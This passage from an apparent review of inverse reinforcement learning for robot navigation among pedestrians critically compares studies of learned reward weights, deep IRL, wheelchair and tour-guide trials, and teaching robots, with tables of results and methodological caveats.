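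The study also did not test on held-out pedestrians. The training loss fell from 1 to about 0.05 over 480 rounds, but this measures the fit to the demonstrations. In the simulated training area, the loss declined but never reached an acceptably low level. The study shows that a learned reward can be part of a working simulated robot, but it gives very little evidence that the reward captures how people walk.

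### Penalising collisions before they happen

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, concentrated on a single feature, which is close to zero unless two people would collide at their present velocities. If they would, it grows roughly as one over the square of the time left before the collision. Gonon and Billard chose this feature because experiments on walking show that people look ahead and adjust their paths to avoid getting too close later, whereas most rewards measure how close people are now.

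When two people 4 metres apart walk straight at each other, each at 1.3 metres per second, an ordinary closeness feature with the width that Gonon and Billard used is practically zero, while the anticipatory feature is about 0.4. Once they have stepped aside and are passing with their centres a metre apart, the closeness feature is 0.14 and the anticipatory feature is zero. A robot with only the closeness feature would have no reason to react until late, and would then be penalised for a polite pass.

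They fitted this feature alongside closeness, acceleration and departure from the person's desired velocity. The last is the goal feature, because the desired velocity points towards the destination. They estimated the weights with Levine and Koltun's method for locally optimal paths. The training data were 22 samples from a shopping mall, each containing several people and lasting 4.8 seconds, for a total of less than two minutes. Fitting took four to seven minutes.

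#### How one feature changes the other weights

Gonon and Billard fitted the reward twice, once with the square of acceleration and once with a smooth version of its size. They use costs, so the signs here are reversed to give reward weights. Each feature is scaled by its 80th percentile, and the weight on acceleration is fixed at −1:

| Feature | Weight with squared acceleration | Weight with size of acceleration |
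|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | −1 | −1 |
| Departure from desired velocity | −0.0385 | −7.5471 |
| Closeness | −0.0007 | −0.0976 |
| Predicted collision | −0.0137 | −0.6593 |

The weight on desired velocity is nearly 200 times larger in the second fit, although the people and their paths are the same. Much of this difference arises because the weights are measured relative to acceleration, whose meaning changed between the fits. Relative to desired velocity, a predicted collision has a weight of 0.36 in the first fit and 0.09 in the second, which is still a large, fourfold difference. Conclusions about how much pedestrians care about keeping to their intended course could therefore be quite different depending on which fit is reported.

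Both fits give predicted collisions far more weight than closeness, about 20 times as much in the first and 7 times as much in the second. This supports the idea that people look ahead. However, the weight on predicted collisions depends on how researchers prepare the data. When Gonon and Billard smoothed the recorded paths too little, the fit gave this feature almost no weight.

#### How well the fitted rewards predict

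Both rewards reproduced paths more accurately than a model in which everyone keeps walking at the same velocity. They also produced far fewer collisions. In 99 samples from the ETH dataset, the constant-velocity model produced 38 collisions, the reward with squared acceleration 4, and the other reward none. (The real pedestrians had 2 by the same count, which treats any approach of two people's centres to within 0.4 metres as a collision.)

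The ETH samples are a fairly demanding test because the weights were fitted to recordings from a different place. The mall samples are much less demanding. Gonon and Billard assigned alternate samples to training and testing, so someone who stayed in view for 10 seconds could appear in both sets. They also started each calculation for the mall samples from the path the person actually took. This tests whether the recorded path is close to a local optimum of the reward, not whether the method can predict the path.

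The ETH predictions also used some information from the future. Gonon and Billard took each person's goal to be whichever of four marked destinations the person faced for most of the second half of the track. The constant-velocity model did not use any future information.

Gonon and Billard also compared their rewards with an IRL method that Kretzschmar and colleagues published in 2016, which is given the endpoint of each path in advance. Their rewards gave more accurate predictions up to about 4 seconds ahead. Beyond that, the older method seemed likely to become more accurate, because knowing the endpoint brings a prediction back towards the true path. Prediction errors are therefore hard to compare between studies that treat goals differently, even when the studies use the same recordings.

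### Separate weights for each person

Gonon and Billard's reward gives everyone in the crowd the same weights, whether they are cautious or bold. Suppose half of all visitors have a weight of −3 per metre near a nurse and the other half have a weight of 0. If visitors choose between two equally long routes, one of which includes a metre near the nurse, 95 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second take the route that avoids the nurse. Overall, 73 percent take it, which gives a fitted weight of about −1. This weight describes neither group and differs from their average of −1.5.

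Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, estimated a separate set of weights for each person, covering distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort. The method adjusts one person's weights at a time until that person's average features match the recorded ones. After each change, it recalculates how everyone would move, treating the crowd as a game in which each person's best path depends on the others' paths.

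This calculation needs a model of how people move, and Chandra and colleagues assumed constant velocity between steps. With that assumption, the paths of people who walk in nearly straight lines provide so little information about the shape of the reward that a matrix the software needs can become unusable. They adjusted the modelled randomness in people's choices until the calculation worked, choosing the size of the adjustment by rule of thumb. This adjustment reduces accuracy somewhat.

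They tested the method on the five ETH and UCY scenes and on Speedway, a new set of recordings from a busy campus intersection. The table gives average displacement errors in metres:

| Scene | Shared weights | Separate weights | Best neural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| HOTEL | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| UNIV | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ZARA1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| ZARA2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
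| Speedway | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The last column shows the lowest error of any neural network in the comparison, and no single network was best everywhere. The networks predict paths directly, without a reward. The IRL method's error is close to theirs, though it uses only three kinds of feature.

In Chandra and colleagues' figures, separate weights reduced the error on Speedway by 35 percent compared with shared weights. They describe this improvement as more than twofold, but that applies to the average error over all six scenes, which fell from 0.50 to 0.23 metres. Separate weights also reduced the error on two further sets of recordings. It fell from 0.42 to 0.23 metres on SCAND, which contains demonstrations of socially compliant robot driving, and from 4.25 to 2.64 on JRDB, by that benchmark's own measure.

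Speedway is the only scene in the table where the method beats every network, but this result comes from only 20 paths, five for each direction of travel, that were left after Chandra and colleagues cleaned the data. They combined paths from three directions at a time to make 500 examples. Most of these groups presumably never crossed the intersection together, so the people in them weren't avoiding each other. Unless the researchers kept some of the 20 paths out of training, the test examples would contain paths from the training examples in new combinations.

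Separate weights for different pedestrians are also hard for a robot to use. The fit can draw on a person's whole path, but a robot has only a few seconds to work out whether a stranger is cautious or bold. It would probably have to start from typical weights and adjust them as it watches. The robot also needs weights of its own, and fitting pedestrians separately doesn't determine whose weights it should adopt.

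### Weighted sums compared with deep IRL

The rewards fitted by Morales and Ferreri, Gonon and Billard, and Chandra and colleagues are all weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Deep IRL doesn't need a predefined list of features, and its supporters argue that social behaviour is too varied for a designer to describe in full. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* similarly objects that handcrafted rewards reduce social behaviour to static criteria, and instead imitates recorded paths without using a reward.

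In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation that is hard to describe with a list of features. A robot and a person approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and the person won't back off. The robot must leave room for the person while it waits, and the right place to wait depends on the shape of the room and where the person is heading.

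Their network receives an overhead picture of the scene, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's velocity and heading, and the robot's goal. It maps a reward to each of 3,600 cells in a 6-by-6-metre area and updates the map as the person moves. The robot plans a path over this map, and ORCA handles immediate collision avoidance. The network was trained on 15 demonstrations by people in a realistic simulator, whereas the pedestrian datasets show people walking in real places.

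Kathuria and colleagues tested the robot in 13 new episodes in the same simulated room, with five runs of each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ORCA with the shortest path | Succeeds only in the three episodes without a deadlock |
| ORCA with a rule to retreat to its starting point | About 82% |
| Deep IRL | About 82% |
| Deep IRL with extra data and smoothing | About 92% |

The retreat rule failed in two episodes because the robot's starting point was in the person's way. It also took about 30 seconds longer than deep IRL on average, since the robot first got stuck and then went all the way back. With deep IRL, the robot learned to wait in a better place, although nobody had defined features for deadlock or good waiting positions. This is a good example of what deep IRL can learn from little data when the task is narrow.

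But the method still depends on choices made by hand. Kathuria and colleagues created additional paths from nearby starting points, marked pauses of more than 3 seconds as deliberate stops, and penalised the network for giving neighbouring cells very different rewards. Without the extra data and smoothing, deep IRL was no more successful than the retreat rule. The improvement from 82 to 92 percent is a difference of six or seven runs out of 65, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

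They did not compare the network with a weighted sum. A reward with features for blocking the doorway and for distance from the person's expected path might have done equally well, and 15 demonstrations could have been enough to estimate its weights. None of the studies here fits both kinds of reward to the same recordings with the same information about goals, so there is no direct evidence that either predicts people's movement better.

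An advantage of weighted sums is that fitting them by maximum likelihood is a convex problem. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this holds whenever a path's reward is linear in its parameters. Convexity is not guaranteed for a neural network, so two training runs on the same recordings may give different rewards.

Weights and preferred values are also easier to check. Morales and Ferreri found the speed limit and the two formations by plotting the drivers' behaviour on each feature next to its preferred value in the reward. A network trained on the same recordings could easily have learned to drive at 1.24 metres per second without anyone noticing that this was the vehicle's limit rather than the drivers' preference.

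Reproducing a neural reward can be difficult too. In *Evaluating MEDIRL*, Gupta and Gunukula (2024) tried to repeat a 2018 study in which Fahad, Chen and Guo used deep IRL to model pedestrians. The original study reported an average displacement error of 0.40 metres, while Gupta and Gunukula got 1.12 metres. They had no code from the original study and had to guess several settings. They also left out the main social input, a map of how people are arranged around a pedestrian, and trained on only 100 lines of data so that the program would run on a laptop. The gap is therefore almost no evidence about whether the original result was right.

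They then changed one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Average displacement error (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12 |
| No discount factor | 1.13 |
| One hidden layer fewer | 1.14 |
| Different activation function | 1.15 |
| Squared error in place of maximum entropy | 1.15 |
| No vertical coordinate | 0.91 |

Gupta and Gunukula conclude that maximum entropy is important because removing it increased the error, but the increase was 3 centimetres on 40 lines of test data and could easily be due to chance. The discount factor was already 0.01, so removing it was bound to make little difference. Leaving out the vertical coordinate was the only change that had a sizeable effect, which makes sense for people walking on flat ground. It also shows that deep IRL still depends on somebody choosing the right inputs.

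Readers can check Kim and Pineau's twelve weights by hand, but checking a neural reward requires the trained network, or at least the code and data to retrain it. Kathuria and colleagues have published their code and dataset, so other researchers could run the missing comparison between the neural reward and a weighted sum.

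## Trials of robots that use learned weights among people

In trials with a real robot, people's reactions to the robot and the limits of its sensors can cause problems that recordings of pedestrians do not capture.

### The wheelchair trial

Kim and Pineau's robotic wheelchair, whose twelve weights were discussed earlier, is an early benchmark for such trials. They counted a path as socially adaptive if it resembled the one a person would drive in similar conditions. One expert recorded 17 demonstrations of 1 to 3 minutes each, driving the wheelchair among people in a university building. Most of the driving was in an open lab and none was in a hallway, so the weights had to work in situations the expert had not demonstrated.

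Kim and Pineau staged three encounters and then moved to a busy hallway. In each setting, they made ten runs with a person at the joystick, ten with the learned weights and ten with the dynamic window approach, a standard planner that treats people as obstacles. The table gives averages, with distances measured from the centre of the wheelchair to the centre of the nearest person:

| Setting | Closest distance (m): driver | Learned weights | Standard planner | Time (s): driver | Learned weights | Standard planner |
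|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, head-on | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.16 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| One pedestrian, crossing | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Several pedestrians | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| Busy hallway | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 45.3 |

In the head-on encounter, the wheelchair's average clearance with the learned weights was within 2 centimetres of the driver's. With ten runs each, the true difference could be about 20 centimetres, but the 46-centimetre gap to the standard planner is well outside that range. Pedestrians often chose a side before the wheelchair turned, so the clearance depended partly on them.

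The crossing encounter shows most clearly how the weights affected the wheelchair's behaviour. When a pedestrian crossed from the right, the learned planner steered towards the pedestrian's current position and passed behind, as expected from the earlier comparison of two cells. The human driver did the same. The standard planner steered away from the pedestrian's current position, which put the wheelchair in the pedestrian's way, and it often had to stop and wait. The learned planner started to turn later than the driver, at 1.54 metres from the pedestrian compared with 1.77. Kim and Pineau attribute this to the camera, which has a field of view of only 57 degrees and so detects people coming from the side late.

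In the third encounter, a group approached while another pedestrian walked towards the goal. The driver and the learned planner both followed that pedestrian, but the planner stopped following sooner and arrived about a second earlier. Kim and Pineau attribute this to the goal feature, which they say matters more once the crowd has passed. However, the rule that returns the wheelchair to its mapped route when no crowd is near could have had the same effect even with quite different weights. Leaving early is an error if the planner is judged by how closely it matches the driver, though a passenger might well prefer it.

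#### Interventions in the hallway

The wheelchair had to travel the length of the hallway and back during normal school hours. A person sat in it and took over when necessary. This person sent 18 percent of the velocity commands when the wheelchair used the learned weights and 68 percent when it used the standard planner.

Operators took over from the standard planner when it got stuck in crowds because it could not join people moving in the same direction. With the learned weights, they took over mainly because of people outside the camera's view, a problem that no change to the weights would have solved.

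The interventions also make the hallway times hard to interpret. A person was driving for most of the standard planner's run, so that planner may only seem faster than the learned one. With the learned weights, the wheelchair took 20 percent longer than the human driver and started avoiding people from farther away.

#### A weak opponent and a substitute for comfort

Kim and Pineau acknowledge that the dynamic window approach was designed for mostly static surroundings. They add that versions for moving obstacles usually require everyone's velocity, which is unrealistic in a crowd. But the learned planner had at least rough information about how people were moving, while the standard planner had none. The two planners also used different sensors (a depth camera and a laser scanner) and searched for paths differently.

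The trial is therefore good evidence that the whole system worked better than the standard one, but it doesn't show that inverse reinforcement learning found better weights than a designer would have. Showing that would have required ten more runs of the same wheelchair with hand-set weights on the same twelve features.

Kim and Pineau suggest that driving like the expert probably made pedestrians and the passenger more comfortable, but they didn't ask the pedestrians or the passenger. They used the wheelchair's similarity to one driver as a proxy for comfort. If that driver was unusually cautious, the wheelchair would have scored well by being unusually cautious too.

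### Changing only the social part of the reward

In *Robot Local Navigation with Learned Social Cost Functions*, Pérez-Higueras, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward by changing only the social term in the planner of an 80-kilogram tour-guide robot. They learned this term from the ETH recordings of pedestrians, as a function of the distance and direction to the nearest person and the way that person is facing.

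The learned term is a flexible function rather than a weighted sum. The planner combined it with existing terms for following the route and avoiding obstacles, and the researchers tuned the learned term's weight by hand. As in Li and colleagues' simulated robot, the trade-off between reaching the goal and being polite therefore didn't come from the demonstrations.

The robot made four runs with each version past people who stood talking, and four past people who walked around. These are the averages for the main versions:

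| Social term | Standing people: closest distance (m) | Time (s) | Moving people: closest distance (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 50.7 | 0.20 | 59.2 |
| Hand-designed personal space | 1.05 | 71.0 | 0.38 | 68.4 |
| Learned, nearest person only | 1.29 | 54.3 | 0.20 | 69.5 |
| Learned, applied to everyone | 1.69 | 58.9 | 0.60 | 61.2 |

The learned term gave people more room than the hand-designed one and took less time when it was applied to everyone nearby. When it was applied only to the nearest person, it worked well if people stood still, but if they moved, the robot came as close to someone as it did with no social term. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues write that all the social versions improved on the basic planner, which is true of the average distance to people but not of the minimum distance in this last case.

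In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues had earlier tested the same kind of reward on recorded pedestrians, comparing the speeds it recommended with the speeds at which people walked. Taking everyone into account increased the error by about 0.04 to 0.06 metres per second in three of six comparisons and made almost no difference in the others. Yet the version that did so gave people the most room when a robot used it. With only four runs per version, this could be luck, but it is also possible that a robot should keep more distance than a pedestrian would.

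The robot later gave tours of the Royal Alcázar in Seville, using the term for the nearest person and a second learned term for crowd density. It completed a 435-metre route twice a day during a week of testing, covering almost 4.5 kilometres. No other planner was tested there for comparison, so the tours show that the system was reliable enough for a crowded site but not how much the learned terms contributed. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues call the improvement over the hand-designed term "not very significant".

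### A telepresence robot and two people talking

A telepresence robot carries a screen and camera around a building for someone who is elsewhere. Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino (2017), in *Teaching Robot Navigation Behaviors to Optimal RRT Planners*, learned a weighted sum of five penalties for one. The penalties are for distance to the goal, closeness to obstacles, and being in front of a person, behind them or on their right. (The paper calls these costs, so a larger weight means a larger negative reward.)

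The planner, RRT\*, grows a tree of random path segments and keeps improving the best route it has found. The method runs the planner several times with the current weights and averages the feature counts of the resulting paths to estimate the expected counts. The rest of the method is maximum-entropy IRL. However, the planner's paths vary only because it has limited time to search, and this variation need not resemble the way people's choices vary.

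In a test with known weights, the average relative error was 7 percent, compared with 17 and 48 percent for two methods based on maximum margin planning. The same planner had produced the demonstrations, which made the task easier than learning from people.

The demonstrations for the real robot came from a laboratory and a care centre for elderly people in Troyes, France, and showed it moving around people who stood still. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues then tested the learned weights in a room of 4.6 by 7.6 metres, with four runs in each arrangement of people. They compared the results with those of a widely used navigation package that treats people as ordinary obstacles. When two people stood talking in the middle of the room, the robot with learned weights avoided disturbing them. When the two people were not interacting, the two systems took similar paths and few of the measurements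 differed much.

None of the five features refers to conversations. The robot probably kept out of this one because the space between two people who face each other is in front of both. The penalty for being in front of a person fades with distance on a scale of 1.2 metres. If this scale is the standard deviation of a bell curve, the penalty midway between two people 1.5 metres apart is about 82 percent of its maximum. If they stand 4 metres apart, it falls to 25 percent and the robot might well pass between them, so a feature for conversations would still be useful in a wide corridor.

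### Learning from failed demonstrations

People can show a robot what not to do as well as what to do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another. They added 59 failures, recorded in a simulator for safety, in which the driver deliberately made the robot run into people, follow them or stand too close.

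Each feature's weight is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the successful demonstrations, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The second is

failure weight = (robot's expected count − average count in the failures) / λ

where the robot starts from the same situations as the failures. Suppose the failed runs spend 4 steps right beside a person and the robot currently spends 1. With λ = 10, the failure weight is −0.3 per step, which pushes the robot further away from people. If the robot and the failed runs have the same count, as they might for reaching the goal, the failure weight is zero. The algorithm starts with a large λ and gradually reduces it, so the failures count for little at first.

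The algorithm keeps adjusting the first part until the robot's counts match those of the successful demonstrations. After that, the failures can affect the final reward only where the successes leave it undetermined, which is where the failures are most needed. If the successful demonstrations were recorded in an empty corridor, for example, a few simulated collisions would be enough to make the weight on closeness to people negative. The size of that weight would depend on λ and on how recklessly somebody drove in the simulator, so it wouldn't measure how much people mind the robot being close.

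In a simulated grid, the reward learned from successful demonstrations alone was flat around an obstacle, while adding failures gave it a dip there. Adding failures still helped when the successful demonstrations came from 2,000 starting situations, which is surprising if failures only fill gaps in the successful demonstrations. But the researchers compared the methods after 60 rounds of training, so faster learning may partly explain the advantage.

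The evidence from the real robot is less direct. Shiarlis and colleagues had no true reward to compare against, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, treated both as true, and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method recovered good behaviour substantially better than ordinary IRL, but they did not run the resulting policy on a robot, leaving that to future work.

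### Tasks whose goal is not a place

The goal of a robot that teaches or persuades is something a person does. Distance to that goal has no obvious meaning, and the robot may be unable to tell whether it has reached the goal.

Hussein, Begum and Petrik, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, studied two short lessons of a kind that therapists use with autistic children. In one, a small humanoid robot waves and says hello, and the student should return the greeting. In the other, the robot points at an object and asks the student what it is. After giving the opening command, the robot should praise a correct response, prompt the student after a missing or wrong one, and end the session if prompting doesn't help.

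The reward depends on which of four actions the robot takes and whether the student has responded properly. Each of the eight combinations is a feature with a value of 1 or 0 and its own weight. The robot has to judge the response from speech, gaze and gestures, all of which it can misread, so the weights determine how sure it must be before it acts.

Hussein and colleagues tested three hand-written rewards. One gave 1 for the right ending and 0 for everything else. With it, the robot never prompted and chose the demonstrated action only 75 percent of the time. Another added penalties of 60 for undeserved praise and 30 for giving up on a student who had answered, and the robot then chose the demonstrated action 91 percent of the time. It praised the student when the estimated probability of a proper response was at least 83 percent, gave up when it was below 9 percent, and prompted in between.

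To learn the weights instead, the researchers temporarily assumed that the sensors were always right. This made each combination of cues a known state, so they could use one of Ng and Russell's original methods. They then put the learned reward back into the problem with uncertain sensors. Two existing methods that handle the uncertainty directly produced robots that gave praise only when they were more than 99 percent sure, so the robots kept prompting people who had already answered.

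Six college students supplied the demonstrations while a person controlled the robot remotely. Four new participants then tested it running on its own:

| Reward | Correct actions, greeting | Correct actions, naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 88% and 90% | 80% and 65% |
| Hand-written | 92% | 85% |
| Learned, assuming perfect sensors | 100% | 90% |

Judging from the percentages, the greeting lesson appears to have had 48 actions and the naming lesson 20. If so, the learned reward beat the hand-written one by four actions in the greeting lesson and by one in the naming lesson. No autistic children took part, and the study measured whether the robot followed the lesson plan, not whether anyone learned from it.

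For ten days, an android receptionist in a shopping mall encouraged visitors to use hand sanitiser. It first learned from a human expert's demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning while the influence of the demonstrations faded. Its final strategy was more proactive and effective than the expert's.

This goes beyond what imitation alone could achieve, but the improvement came from practice after the demonstrations, so it isn't evidence that the learned reward was accurate. A robot with this job needs features such as whether a visitor is approaching, is paying attention or has already used the sanitiser. It also needs a feature for annoyance, because a reward that counts only how many people use the sanitiser doesn't penalise the robot for pestering those who have refused.

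#### When the robot's goal depends on someone else's

In *ARMCHAIR*, Caregnato-Neto, Siebert and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to predict which of a set of locations a person would visit. Two robots go to the locations the person is likely to skip, so an error in the learned reward could send a robot to the wrong destination rather than just make it pass too close to someone. The learned reward describes the person, while the robots' own objective has hand-set weights of 5 for each location and 0.01 for effort.

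This study used a simulated person instead of real people for both the demonstrations and the tests, with 1,000 runs in each of two environments. In the environment with widely spaced locations, the simulated person visited an average of 2.7 of the 4 locations alone, while the team visited all 4 with the robots' help. Robots that kept updating their plans had 0.001 collisions per run, compared with 0.58 for robots that planned only once. Both versions used the same learned model of the person, so this difference shows the value of replanning, not of inverse reinforcement learning. The simulated person also moved at a constant speed and ignored the robots, which real people are unlikely to do.

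### What people thought of the robots

The wheelchair, tour-guide and telepresence trials measured distances, times and paths, and the teaching trial measured correct actions. These measures can't show whether people found a robot considerate. For example, a clearance of 1.6 metres might feel polite in one hallway but too timid in another. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues planned to ask pedestrians in future work how they perceived the different versions of the tour guide.

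Newer studies don't necessarily fill this gap. ARMCHAIR and the doorway study by Kathuria and colleagues both relied on simulation. The 2025 review by Alyassi and colleagues lists 13 methods that turn sensor readings directly into motion commands, 11 of which have been shown working in the real world. But only one of the 13 learned from expert demonstrations, and showing that a robot can move among people doesn't establish what those people thought of it. The review's own comparison of methods was also done in simulation.

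The people who taught robot arms in Merker and colleagues' studies rated the experience, but their ratings may have little to do with how people feel when they meet a robot in a corridor.
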